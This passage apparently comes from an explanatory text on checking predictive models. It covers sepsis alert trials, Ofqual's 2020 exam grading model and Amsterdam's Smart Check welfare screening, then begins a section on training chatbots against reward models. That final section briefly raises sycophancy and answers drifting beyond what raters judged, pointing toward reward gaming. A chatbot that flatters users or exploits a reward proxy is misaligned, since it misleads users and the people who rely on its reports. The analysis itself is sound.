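Tarabichi's trial at MetroHealth, a Cleveland hospital system that treats many patients with low incomes, randomly assigned emergency patients to one of two groups. One group received standard care. For the other, Epic's warning appeared in the record and pharmacists received a notification. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, reports that among the 598 patients with sepsis, the median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the warning and 3.0 hours without it. Patients in the warning group also spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 for those who received standard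 care.

Barey told Siwicki that these patients had shorter stays and lived longer. But Hospital Pharmacy Europe reported that the differences in length of stay and hospital mortality were not statistically significant, so the trial is stronger evidence of faster treatment than of saved lives.

The trial and the Michigan studies are compatible because they used different criteria. The Michigan researchers measured how well the score ranked patients, while Tarabichi's team measured how quickly patients got antibiotics and how they fared. Tarabichi told Case Western Reserve University that other studies had examined the score "in isolation". A warning that only confirms a doctor's suspicion can still save time if it also brings in a pharmacist who gets the drugs to the patient. But the trial tested the warning and the pharmacists together, so it cannot show how much the score itself contributed.

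Epic has also cited a study in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after a hospital introduced alerts. Dutta and colleagues point out that this study identified sepsis from billing codes, and that staff looking for sepsis may record a larger number of mild cases. Suppose that 20 of 100 recorded patients die before the alerts begin. Afterwards, staff record 100 similar patients, of whom 20 die, plus 50 patients with milder sepsis, of whom two die. The death rate falls from 20% to about 15%, although the alerts have saved nobody.

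COMPOSER, a system developed at the University of California San Diego, has also had promising results. It predicts whether sepsis will begin within the next four hours and sends its alerts to nurses. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared patients in two emergency departments before and after its introduction. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* reports that this comparison found a 17% relative fall in hospital deaths from sepsis. COMPOSER's inputs include medications, so predicting sepsis hours ahead does not by itself rule out leakage. Other changes over the same period may also have contributed to the fall.

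Researchers studying another system, TREWS, excluded alerts that followed treatment by analysing only patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before anyone gave antibiotics. Among these 6,877 patients at five hospitals, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, according to *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*. Clinicians were free to decide which patients to attend to first, so those choices may explain part of the difference.

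## England's 2020 exam grades: choosing a model by replaying an earlier year

Ofqual, the exam regulator for England, could not compare its 2020 grading model's predictions with actual results from that year, because the exams never took place. A hospital can make this kind of comparison for a sepsis model by running it on new patients with the scores hidden from staff, then checking the scores against what happened.

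On 18 March 2020, early in the coronavirus pandemic, the government announced it was cancelling that summer's exams. They included GCSEs, which pupils take at 16, and A levels, which they take at 18 and universities use to select students. The government still wanted every pupil to get a grade. On 31 March the education secretary told Ofqual to ensure, as far as possible, that "the distribution of grades follows a similar profile to that in previous years".

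Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), an interim report published with the A level results in August, says the main aim was to award pupils the grades they would most likely have achieved in the exams. Ofqual also wanted a common method that exam boards could deliver on time, that did not systematically disadvantage any group, and that was easy to explain.

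For each pupil in each subject, teachers supplied the grade they thought the pupil would most likely have got and the pupil's rank among everyone taking the subject at the school. The teachers' grades were generous. At A level, 13.9% of them were A*, the top grade, compared with 7.7% of exam results in 2019. Ofqual had expected this and had planned from the start to adjust the grades statistically.

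Ofqual used a statistical standardisation model, not machine learning, and people fixed every step of the arithmetic in advance. But it chose the model from eleven candidates with the help of an automated score on past results, much as developers choose among trained models.

### Eleven candidates and one earlier year

Ofqual first ruled out two simpler ideas. Lowering every school's grades by the same amount would have rewarded the most generous schools and penalised the cautious ones. Predicting each pupil's grade from their own earlier exams would have been unreliable, because GCSE results correlate with A level results at only 0.57 to 0.71. Ofqual also thought such predictions might be "akin to profiling".

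All eleven candidate models predicted how many of each grade a school should get in a subject, then assigned them in the order of the teachers' ranking. Five predicted exam marks from pupils' earlier results, and three predicted the probability of each grade. The other three, called Direct Centre Performance models ("centre" is the exam system's word for a school or college), started from the school's recent grades in the subject and adjusted them if this year's pupils had stronger or weaker earlier results.

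To compare the candidates, Ofqual and the exam boards replayed 2019. Each candidate predicted that year's grades from data for earlier years, and its score was the share of pupils whose predicted grade $\hat g_i$ exactly matched the real grade $g_i$:

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\hat g_i=g_i]$$

The testers also made each candidate model reproduce the appropriate national results for the subject, so the test included the minister's requirement. The table shows the accuracy of five candidate models in the four A levels that Ofqual used for the comparison.

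| Candidate | Biology | French | Drama | Religious studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct Centre Performance (chosen) | 65.7% | 50.0% | 52.9% | 56.7% |
| Modified Direct Centre Performance | 66.4% | 51.5% | 53.8% | 58.4% |
| Best of the mark-based models | 65.6% | 51.3% | 54.0% | 58.4% |
| Multilevel model of grade probabilities | 65.3% | 51.2% | 53.9% | 58.2% |
| Weakest of the mark-based models | 38.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% | 33.0% |

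According to its *Executive summary* (2020), Ofqual chose the model that predicted grades most accurately without systematically affecting particular groups. But the modified version, which relied less on past results when a school had few of them, was more accurate than the chosen one in all four A levels and all four GCSEs tested. The differences were small. The largest, in religious studies, was 1.7 percentage points, or about 275 of some 16,000 pupils. At GCSE, Direct Centre Performance was clearly more accurate than the other families in the biggest subjects. In mathematics it predicted 74.0% of grades correctly, compared with 71.4% for the best model from outside the family.

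Practical considerations then narrowed the choice. Four exam boards had to apply the same method to as many as 157 qualifications at once. Some of the other models had failed to converge, meaning the fitting procedure never settled on stable values. Direct Centre Performance needed only tables and arithmetic, and schools could follow the reasoning.

Ofqual then checked whether the errors of the two remaining versions, standard and modified, depended on the kinds of pupils a school had. Suppose one school's share of pupils with special educational needs was 10 percentage points higher than another's. In GCSE English language, the standard version would overstate that school's rate of passes at grade 4 or above by about 0.5 percentage points relative to the other school, and the modified version by about 1.5. Ofqual did not rely on a single number to choose between the versions. It chose the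 standard one because these effects, though small for both, were mostly smaller for it.

### What the replay could not test

Nobody had collected teachers' rankings in 2019, so Ofqual ranked each school's pupils by the marks they got in that year's exams. Every candidate model was therefore given the correct ranking of pupils, and the test measured only how well each model predicted the number of each grade at each school.

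Suppose that three of ten pupils at a school earn an A, four a B and three a C, and that a model predicts these numbers perfectly. In the replay it gets all ten grades right. If real teachers rank the third and fourth pupils in the wrong order, and also the seventh and eighth, four pupils get the wrong grade and accuracy falls to 60%.

Assuming correct rankings probably did little harm to the comparison between candidate models, since ranking mistakes would have made all of them less accurate. But it made the accuracy figures too high as a forecast for 2020, and Ofqual acknowledges the assumption. Ofqual also estimated the accuracy on the same year it had used to choose the model, although this matters much less because there were so few candidate models.

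The replay also could not score a method based mainly on teachers' grades, because no comparable grades existed for 2019. Ofqual gave this as one argument against relying on teachers' grades, but a lack of test data doesn't show that a method is worse. Studies of earlier predictions suggest that about half of teachers' estimates are exactly right, a third too high and a sixth too low. That accuracy is clearly worse than the model's in biology, but about as good as its accuracy in French, where the model had the advantage of a perfect ranking.

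### How past results limited a pupil's grade

For an A level subject, the chosen model worked as follows:

1. Take the grades that the school's pupils got in the subject from 2017 to 2019.
2. Divide pupils nationally into tenths by their GCSE results, and record what share of each tenth went on to get each A level grade.
3. Use this national table to predict grades for the school's earlier pupils and for this year's pupils.
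4. Adjust the school's past results by the difference between the two predictions.
5. Give out the resulting grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.
6. Turn each pupil's position into a notional mark, and set national grade boundaries that bring the totals close to the national prediction.

For each grade $k$, the fourth step is

$$P_k=c_k+r\,(q_k-p_k)$$

Here $c_k$ is the share of the school's earlier pupils who got grade $k$ or better, $p_k$ is the share that the national table predicts for them, and $q_k$ is the share it predicts for this year's pupils. The factor $r$ is the share with usable GCSE records among this year's pupils or the earlier pupils, whichever is lower.

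Ofqual works through an example of a school with 35 pupils. Six of its 89 earlier pupils, or 6.7%, got an A*. The national table predicts 5.2% for the earlier pupils and 6.5% for this year's, and $r$ is 0.89. The predicted share of A*s is therefore $6.7+0.89\times(6.5-5.2)=7.9\%$, or 2.8 pupils, so the three top-ranked pupils get an A*. The fourth gets an A, even if the teachers believe that five pupils have earned an A*. Four of the 89 earlier pupils failed, and the pupil ranked 35th fails whatever grade the teachers gave. Only the national boundaries in the last step can change these grades, mainly for pupils close to a boundary.

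Even a pupil with excellent GCSE results may not get a higher grade than the school's earlier pupils did. Suppose a school enters 20 pupils a year, all with GCSE records, and has had no A* in three years. This year's group is like the earlier ones, except that one pupil is in the top decile nationally instead of the fifth decile. In Ofqual's example table, 36.1% of pupils in the top decile get an A*, compared with 0.5% in the fifth. The pupil therefore raises the school's predicted share of A*s by $35.6/20=1.8$ percentage points. In a group of 20, that is 0.36 of an A*, which rounds to zero.

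Ofqual also decided not to give higher grades to schools whose results had been improving, reasoning that such trends are rarely consistent. In 2015 and 2016, only 0.8% of schools had GCSE results that rose by more than the national average change in both years. The decision disadvantaged the few schools that really were improving. Schools Week (2021) published correspondence after a freedom of information request that includes this complaint and a warning that the method would leave inequality "baked into the system".

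### The exception for small classes

Past results say little about a class of four, so the model relied on teachers' grades when numbers were low. It measured size by the harmonic mean of this year's entry and the total entry over the earlier years:

$$H=\left(\frac{0.5}{n_{\text{now}}}+\frac{0.5}{n_{\text{past}}}\right)^{-1}$$

If $H$ was below 5, pupils received their teachers' grades. If it was above 15, the teachers' grades had no influence. In between, the model gave the teachers' grades a weight of $(15-H)/10$. A class of 8 with 24 earlier pupils has $H=12$, so the teachers' grades counted for 30%.

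Because teachers' grades were generous, this exception raised results in subjects with small classes. In German, 70% of schools were below the lower threshold, and the share of grades at A or above rose by 13.3 percentage points from 2019. In psychology, where 8% of schools were below it, the share rose by 0.5 points. Ofqual could have cancelled the effect by marking down larger classes, but decided this would be unfair to the pupils in them.

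Results also rose more in some types of school than in others. At independent schools, which charge fees, the share of A levels at A or above went from 43.9% to 48.6%. At comprehensives, which do not select by ability, it went from 19.8% to 21.8%, and at sixth-form and further education colleges from 20.5% to 20.8%. Independent schools gained the most in percentage points, but relative to the starting share their rise was about 11%, close to the 10% at comprehensives. The colleges gained least on either measure, probably in part because their classes tend to be large.

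### Accuracy for everyone and fairness to one pupil

Ofqual went on to replay 2019 with the chosen model in 55 A level subjects, without the exception for small classes.

| Subject | Exactly right | Right or one grade out |
|---|---|---|
| History | 67.9% | 98.6% |
| Psychology | 65.2% | 98.5% |
| Mathematics | 60.6% | 96.1% |
| Physics | 58.5% | 95.5% |
| Law | 55.5% | 95.6% |
| Electronics | 51.9% | 94.4% |

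When Ofqual left out schools with fewer than ten entries, more than 90% of predictions were within one grade in 51 of the 55 subjects. But a single grade can decide a university place. In mathematics, the model gave about 33,000 of 84,000 pupils the wrong grade, even with a perfect ranking.

Ofqual compared these figures with ordinary exam marking, where an examiner's marks do not always lead to the grade a senior examiner would have given, and found similar ranges. The comparison favours the model because it uses pupils' rank order from real exams. A marking error also concerns the pupil's own work, which another examiner can review, whereas an error by the model may come entirely from the results of people who left the school years ago.

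A hypothetical example shows why such errors barely affect the accuracy measure. Each of 100 schools enters 20 pupils and has had no A* in three years. This year, five of the schools each have one pupil who would earn an A* in an exam. A model that gives no A*s is right about the top grade for 1,995 of the 2,000 pupils, or 99.75%. Past results don't show which five schools have these pupils, so no model based on those results is likely to do better. Yet all five errors fall on the pupils who most outperform their school's record.

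The teachers at those five schools might well have known which pupil deserved an A*. Suppose teachers at 30 schools each name one A* pupil per school, including all five who deserve it. Using their grades would give those five the right grade but give 25 others a grade that is too high, and accuracy would fall to 98.75%. Developers who select by accuracy would reject the teachers' grades, but someone who thinks an undeserved low grade is more than five times as bad as an undeserved high one would prefer them.

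Ofqual wrote that grades that were too low would have "far more significant consequences" for pupils than grades that were too high, but its accuracy measure counted both errors equally. A measure that penalised overly low grades more heavily would have favoured more generous models, which would have conflicted with the minister's instruction. Ofqual was lenient in other ways, for example by assuming that no pupil would have missed an exam.

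### Results day and the withdrawal

When pupils received their A level results on 13 August, 39.1% of the grades, or about 281,000, were lower than the teachers' estimates. Another 58.7% were the same and 2.2% were higher. Most of the reductions were by one grade, but about 25,000 were by two or more.

The choice among the eleven candidates had little effect on the overall scale of these reductions, but it did determine which pupils' grades were reduced. On average, the teachers' grades were about half a grade higher than the 2019 results, so any method that restored the 2019 distribution would have had to remove about 52 grade steps for every 100 entries. The chosen model removed about 41.

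The Royal Statistical Society asked the Office for Statistics Regulation for a formal review. Research Live's *Statistics body calls for exam results review* reported that the society was concerned about the models' quality and trustworthiness. The society's vice-president Sharon Witherspoon, quoted in AOL's *Statistical models used to award exam results to be reviewed* (2020), blamed a lack of transparency for "significant distress for thousands of students". Ofqual had included transparency among its aims but made clear after a public consultation that the other aims took priority.

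Ofqual defended the adjustment mainly as a matter of fairness between schools. Without it, a pupil whose teachers had graded strictly would have lost out to an equally good pupil with generous teachers. Ofqual also compared the results of different groups of pupils with those of earlier years, and found no evidence that the process had introduced bias. Among pupils eligible for free school meals, a common sign of low family income, 18.0% of grades were A or above, compared with 18.1% in 2019. Among other pupils, the share rose from 24.2% to 25.1%. The gap was 7.1 percentage points, up from 6.1 in 2019 and 6.7 in 2018. The eligible pupils' GCSE results were slightly weaker than the year before, which may explain some of the change.

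This analysis is reasonable evidence that the model didn't introduce a large new bias affecting whole groups, but it can't detect unfairness to individuals within them. If the model wrongly lowers one poorer pupil's grade and wrongly raises another's by the same amount, the group's average stays the same. The analysis also treats the gaps between groups in earlier years as the standard. Ofqual said that it did not intend to reduce existing inequalities, only to avoid making them worse.

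On 17 August, four days after the results came out, the authorities decided to award the teachers' grades instead (Ofqual, *Letter to Heads of Centre*, 2020). *Grading gaps in summer 2020* (Noden, Rutherford and colleagues, 2021) says the calculated grades "did not command public confidence". The switch could happen so quickly because the teachers' grades were already on file for nearly every pupil. Pupils could also see their own results and compare them with what their teachers expected, which patients can't do with a score that predicts their medical costs.

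According to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020), each pupil received the higher of the teachers' grade and the calculated grade. Based on the interim figures, at least 37.7% of A level grades must have been A or above. The share cannot have been much above 40%, because the model had given so few pupils a higher grade than their teachers had. In 2019 the share was 25.2%, only about one percentage point different from 2018. Pupils from 2019 who were competing for the same university places were now at a disadvantage, and the differences between strict and generous schools that Ofqual had tried to remove were back.

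Choosing a different one of the eleven candidate models would probably not have prevented the withdrawal. All of them gave each school a predicted set of grades to share out, so the replay could not test whether pupils would accept being graded in this way. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had their own regulators and models. *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*, the Office for Statistics Regulation's 2021 review, found that the details differed but that all four countries had combined teachers' grades, rankings and past results in some way. The other regulators had to abandon their models too, according to the Royal Statistical Society's *RSS welcomes the publication of OSR’s review*. The Office for Statistics Regulation's announcement of the review, *OSR publish review of the approach to developing statistical models*, expressed concern that public bodies had become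 less willing to use statistical models for fear of a backlash.

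## Amsterdam's welfare screening: adding fairness to the criterion

Amsterdam could first test Smart Check, a system for deciding which welfare applications to investigate, on a limited number of real applicants, whereas England's exam regulator had to apply its grading model to every pupil at once. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019, ran the trial in 2023 and stopped the project that November.

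The Dutch national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits, and had falsely accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children, over six years. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam therefore wanted Smart Check to find errors and also to treat groups of applicants equally. The developers knew that the city would cancel the project if they could not correct its biases.

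Most of the public evidence comes from the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, which worked with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The city gave the journalists several versions of the model. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so officials ran the journalists' tests themselves and returned only the totals, as Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes.

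### A model trained on earlier suspicions

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators. The investigators may ask for bank records, summon the applicant or visit the person's home unannounced. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing.

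Smart Check was meant to take over the first screening. The city hoped it would send fewer people to the investigators, and that a larger share of those it sent would have made real errors. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the aim was to keep people out of debt more than to catch fraudsters, because applicants who receive too much have to pay it back.

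The model used 15 inputs, including earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid inputs such as postcodes that can reveal ethnicity. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model in which each input makes its own contribution to the score. In its simplest form,

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q}=\beta_0+\sum_{j=1}^{15} f_j(x_j)$$

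Here $q$ is the score, the estimated probability that an application is worth investigating, $x_j$ is the value of input $j$, and $\beta_0$ is a constant. Training builds each curve $f_j$ from many small corrections. Anyone can plot the curves and see, for example, how much a third address adds to the score. This makes it easier to explain a flag to an applicant, but the curves cannot show whether the training labels were right.

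The labels came from 3,400 past investigations by city staff. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", but caseworkers flagged only around 7% of beneficiaries, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city admitted that the labelling was open to subjective interpretation. Sennay Ghebreab, director of a University of Amsterdam laboratory that the city consulted, warned that a model trained on such records would learn historic biases.

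### Applicants nobody had investigated

A past investigation shows whether an application that had already aroused suspicion contained an error. It gives no evidence about applicants nobody investigated, just as the coeliac tests gave none about untested patients. Records of these investigations can also make one group look riskier than another when it is not.

Suppose 1,000 applicants have a Western nationality and 1,000 have a non-Western one, and 80 applications in each group contain serious errors. Caseworkers send 100 people from each group to the investigators, who find errors in 40 of the Western applications and 60 of the non-Western ones. The caseworkers have therefore wrongly flagged more Western applicants (60) than non-Western ones (40). Yet the error rate in the records is 60% for non-Western applicants and 40% for Western ones, so a model trained on them will give higher scores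 to people with characteristics that are common in the non-Western group. The 60 applications with errors that the caseworkers missed are among the 1,800 that have no label because they were not investigated.

In *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a report for the Dutch human rights institute, Weerts (2026) explains that if only people who were checked have labels, testers cannot reliably estimate how often a system flags correct applications or misses incorrect ones without further assumptions. Ideally, an organisation would label a random sample, in which every applicant has the same chance of being checked.

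Some of the 14 data professionals whom Weerts interviewed found random checks hard to justify. Inspectors may see little point in examining people who have almost certainly done nothing wrong, and violations can be so rare that the sample has to be very large. In Amsterdam, a council representing welfare recipients said that around 3% of applications were fraudulent. At that rate, 1,000 random investigations would find about 30 cases of fraud and burden about 970 other people.

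### Which applicants the first version wrongly flagged

The city ran the first version on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Staff then reinvestigated the ones it flagged, without any consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports give the original model's results by four measures of fairness:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
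| False discovery rate: share of flagged applicants who were wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive share: share of all applicants who were wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate: share of applicants not worth investigating who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on three of the measures, but Dutch applicants had the higher false discovery rate. The city chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It rejected the false discovery rate as too focused on the efficiency of the predictions. If it had chosen that measure, it would have had to correct the model in the opposite direction.

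The false positive share is also easier to calculate than the false positive rate. The city needs to know only how many people applied and which flags were wrong, whereas the rate also requires labels for the people the model did not flag. But the false positive share does not count missed errors. A model that flags nobody has a share of zero in every group, so the measure is useful only alongside a test of how well the model finds errors.

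The figures in the table also imply how common the label "investigation-worthy" was. Dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate gives the proportion of applicants not worth investigating, which was 53% for Dutch and 40% for non-Dutch applicants. The other 47% and 60% had the label. Both proportions are far above the usual 7% of people flagged, so the table is probably a poor guide to how often the model would wrongly flag ordinary applicants.

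By the city's chosen measure, the first version was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens. It was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which organisations rarely do before introducing such a system. The caseworkers had the opposite biases, and were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women. The example with 2,000 applicants shows how a model trained on cases selected by biased people could acquire the opposite bias. Nobody has established that this happened in Amsterdam. The model could also have become biased against non-Dutch applicants because investigators judged them more harshly.

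### Reweighting the training data

The developers responded by reweighting the training data, which changes how much each past case counts in the loss:

$$\hat w=\arg\min_w\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i\,L\big(f_w(x_i),y_i\big)$$

The weight $v_i$ depends on the applicant's nationality and label. The developers gave more weight to Western applicants labelled as worth investigating and less to non-Western applicants with that label. They did the reverse for applicants labelled as not worth investigating. The developers used nationality during training, but the model still did not take it as an input.

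A common way to set the weights is to make the label equally frequent in every group. For a case in group $g$ with label $y$,

$$v=\frac{n_g\,n_y}{n\,n_{g,y}}$$

where $n_g$ is the number of cases in the group, $n_y$ the number with the label, $n_{g,y}$ the number with both and $n$ the total. For the 200 investigations in the earlier example, the weights would be:

| Group and outcome | Cases | Weight | Weighted cases |
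|---|---|---|---|
| Western, error found | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Western, no error | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, error found | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, no error | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |

Now suppose that 90 of the 100 non-Western applicants and 10 of the 100 Western ones have had several addresses, and that within each group, having had several addresses is unrelated to errors. In the unweighted records, 58 of the 100 people with several addresses made errors, compared with 42 of the other 100. A model that uses only this input would give people with several addresses a score of 0.58. The city's threshold was 0.56, so the model would flag all of them, including 36 non-Western and 6 Western applicants who had made no error. With the weights, everyone would score 0.50, whether or not they had had several addresses.

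The weights remove a false pattern if the two groups make errors equally often, as in this example, but they hide a real difference if one group makes more errors, perhaps because the forms are in a language its members know less well. The procedure is the same in both cases because it uses only the recorded labels.

Equalising the labels does not guarantee equal false positive shares, so the developers had to measure those separately afterwards. Fairness affected development twice, first through the weights in the loss and then as a test the finished model had to pass.

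The reweighted model passed, with almost the same false positive share now for Western and non-Western applicants. Dutch and non-Dutch applicants were also equally likely to be wrongly flagged. In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. Paul de Koning, a consultant who managed the pilot, said the team could continue because the model was fair.

The developers had corrected only for nationality. Men were still more likely than women to be wrongly flagged, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants widened. The city did not notice the widening gap because it had not included whether applicants had children in its bias analysis.

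The gap in the false discovery rate also grew substantially. When groups differ in how often they are worth investigating, some combinations of measures make such trade-offs unavoidable, as the dispute over COMPAS showed. Lighthouse Reports call them mathematically guaranteed, but that is too strong for the combination the city chose. If a model flags 30 of every 100 applicants in each group and 10 of those flags are wrong, the share flagged, the false discovery rate and the false positive share are the same in both groups, however many errors the model misses in either. The wider gap therefore resulted from this particular correction, and another might have avoided it.

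### The live pilot

Smart Check began screening real applications in a 2023 pilot. Sources disagree about when the pilot started, but it ran for several months and ended by August. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications. According to *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, one enforcement employee checked whether each flagged application needed investigating, a second then investigated it, and a third made the final decision. Staff could also refer applications that the model had not flagged.

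Several of the biases had now reversed. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. Before the pilot, caseworkers had also wrongly flagged these two groups more often.

Accounts conflict on how well the model found errors. Lighthouse Reports found that the city investigated more people than before, while the chance that an investigation was justified hardly changed. The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, describes a final evaluation in which the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. The platform calls the bias analysis inconclusive.

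The design of the pilot makes this disagreement hard to settle. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so there was no comparison group screened by caseworkers in the same months. According to the Pulitzer Center, a human reviewed the same applications, but this may refer to the checks that followed a flag. The journalists' figures are public and broken down by group, which makes their account easier to check. But the figures also have weaknesses, because the city could not reproduce its original split between training and test data, and some of its new totals differed from those in its bias report.

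### Why the model did worse in use

The large number of investigations has a likely explanation. The model learned from data in which about half the cases were worth investigating, so it expected far too many among ordinary applicants. If the true share were 7%, and the inputs were related to errors in the same way as before, the real odds for someone exactly at the threshold would be

$$\frac{0.56}{0.44}\times\frac{7/93}{50/50}\approx 0.096$$

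This is a probability of about 9%, even though the model's score was 56%. Lighthouse Reports also concludes that the threshold was too low and that the city could easily have raised it. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of investigations but would not necessarily have made the errors equal between groups.

Chance may explain part of the reversal. Suppose the pilot had included 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women. The figure for women is about 22% higher, but a difference at least this large would occur about 15% of the time if the model treated men and women alike. If the model had wrongly flagged twice as many people in each group, the probability would be about 3%. A 22% gap can therefore be weak or fairly strong evidence of bias, depending on how many people were wrongly flagged. Chance is a less convincing explanation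 for the whole pattern because most of the biases reversed, although the groups overlap, so their results are not independent.

The correction may also have fitted the test data too closely. If the developers judged the reweighted model on the same applications that had revealed the bias, its scores were equal partly because they had chosen a correction that worked for those applicants. Weights that corrected for a pattern among applicants in 2021 could then be too strong in 2023 and shift the errors to Dutch applicants.

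This is plausible for nationality but explains less about gender, because the developers did not use gender to set the weights. After the correction, men were still more likely than women to be wrongly flagged in the tests, but women were more likely to be wrongly flagged in the pilot. The weights were in place both times, so something else must have differed between the test and the pilot.

The applicants may have changed in the intervening two years, or the staff may have judged flagged applications differently. A flag counts as wrong only when an employee decides that the application did not need investigating. If employees became more lenient towards some applicants once their decisions had real consequences, the false positive share would change even if the model's flags stayed the same. The published totals do not separate these explanations, but they suggest that the correction for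 nationality cannot account for all the changes.

### Stopping the project

In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the Smart Check pilot because the city could not be certain that the system would not discriminate. De Koning and others had wanted about 12 more months to test and improve it, but the council agreed to end the project on 17 April 2024.

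Certainty was an unrealistic standard for a pilot of this size. In the example with 80 men and 98 women, the city would have needed about 6,000 applications to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. Another 12 months might have provided roughly that number, but would also have exposed thousands more applicants to a possibly biased model, unless the city had gone back to checking flags without consequences for applicants.

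Stopping was relatively easy because the welfare department did not yet depend on the model. City staff had built most of the system themselves, and caseworkers could take over the screening again. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. It had also measured errors by group from the beginning. Without those figures, it might have responded to the extra investigations by adjusting the threshold and continuing.

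In March 2022, the Participation Council, an advisory body of welfare recipients and their representatives, called for an end to the project. Two months later, the city's analysts ran the first version and found it heavily biased against migrants and men. The Participation Council considered it disproportionate to process so much personal data to find a small number of irregularities. It also called the use of age discriminatory, and the developers removed age and some other inputs in response. But most of its objections concerned whether the city should profile applicants at all, and a better fairness score could not have answered them. In January 2024, the city council abolished the Participation Council, saying an evaluation had found that it was not working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024).

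Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, also opposed the project. He pointed out that a model can be fair to migrants as a whole and still treat migrant women unfairly, or migrant women in certain postcodes. Each narrower group has fewer people, so bias against it is harder to measure. De Zwart suggested that the city look instead for residents who are entitled to welfare but do not apply. The label for such a system would still be incomplete, but a wrong flag would lead to an unnecessary offer of help rather than an investigation.

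Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, stressed that ending it also meant returning to caseworkers, whose screening was biased too. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. Their objection is a good one if the city could only choose between the two methods, but it does not by itself justify adopting Smart Check. The pilot gave no clear evidence that the model was fairer, and the city could have tried to correct the caseworkers' biases directly.

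Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed publication several times. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, said that year that Amsterdam would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. The Algorithm Register lists Smart Check as "out of use", but its entry, last changed in September 2025, still describes the model as better than staff at judging which applications to investigate. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that there are comparatively few independent evaluations of AI systems in use by public bodies.

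## Language models trained on an automated judge of quality

City staff in Amsterdam could reinvestigate the applications that Smart Check flagged and decide which flags were wrong. A chatbot writes far too many answers during training for people to read, so its developers use software to score the answers and adjust the chatbot to raise the scores. These scores are proxies for the quality of an answer. They may come from a model that imitates human raters, from users' clicks, or from a program that tests code the chatbot has written.

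### How ratings become a reward

A chatbot starts as a language model, a system that has learned to continue text. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the later steps. Developers first train the model to imitate a broad set of ideal answers written by people or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and the training algorithm makes higher-rated answers more likely and lower-rated ones less likely.

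One common signal is a reward model, a second model that predicts human ratings. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model gives each answer a number $\hat r$, and training adjusts its weights until the differences between these numbers match the raters' choices. The usual formula is

$$P(\text{raters prefer } a \text{ to } b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat r(a)-\hat r(b))}}$$

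If answer $a$ scores 2 and answer $b$ scores 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that a rater prefers $a$. Once the reward model predicts the choices well enough, it replaces the raters, and the developers look for the chatbot with the highest average score:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)\le K$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ an answer, $\pi$ the new chatbot's probabilities for possible answers, and $\pi_0$ the probabilities before this stage of training. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$ over the answers the new chatbot writes. It is zero if the probabilities have not changed and grows as they move away from $\pi_0$. The developers set the limit $K$.

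### Answers that nobody has rated

Northpointe could change how many points its risk score gave a defendant for age, but that didn't change what the defendant had done or would do next. Held-out cases therefore gave a fair idea of how well the score would predict new arrests among similar people. A language model, by contrast, writes the answers that the judge scores, and every training step changes what it writes. After enough steps, its answers may be unlike any that the raters compared.

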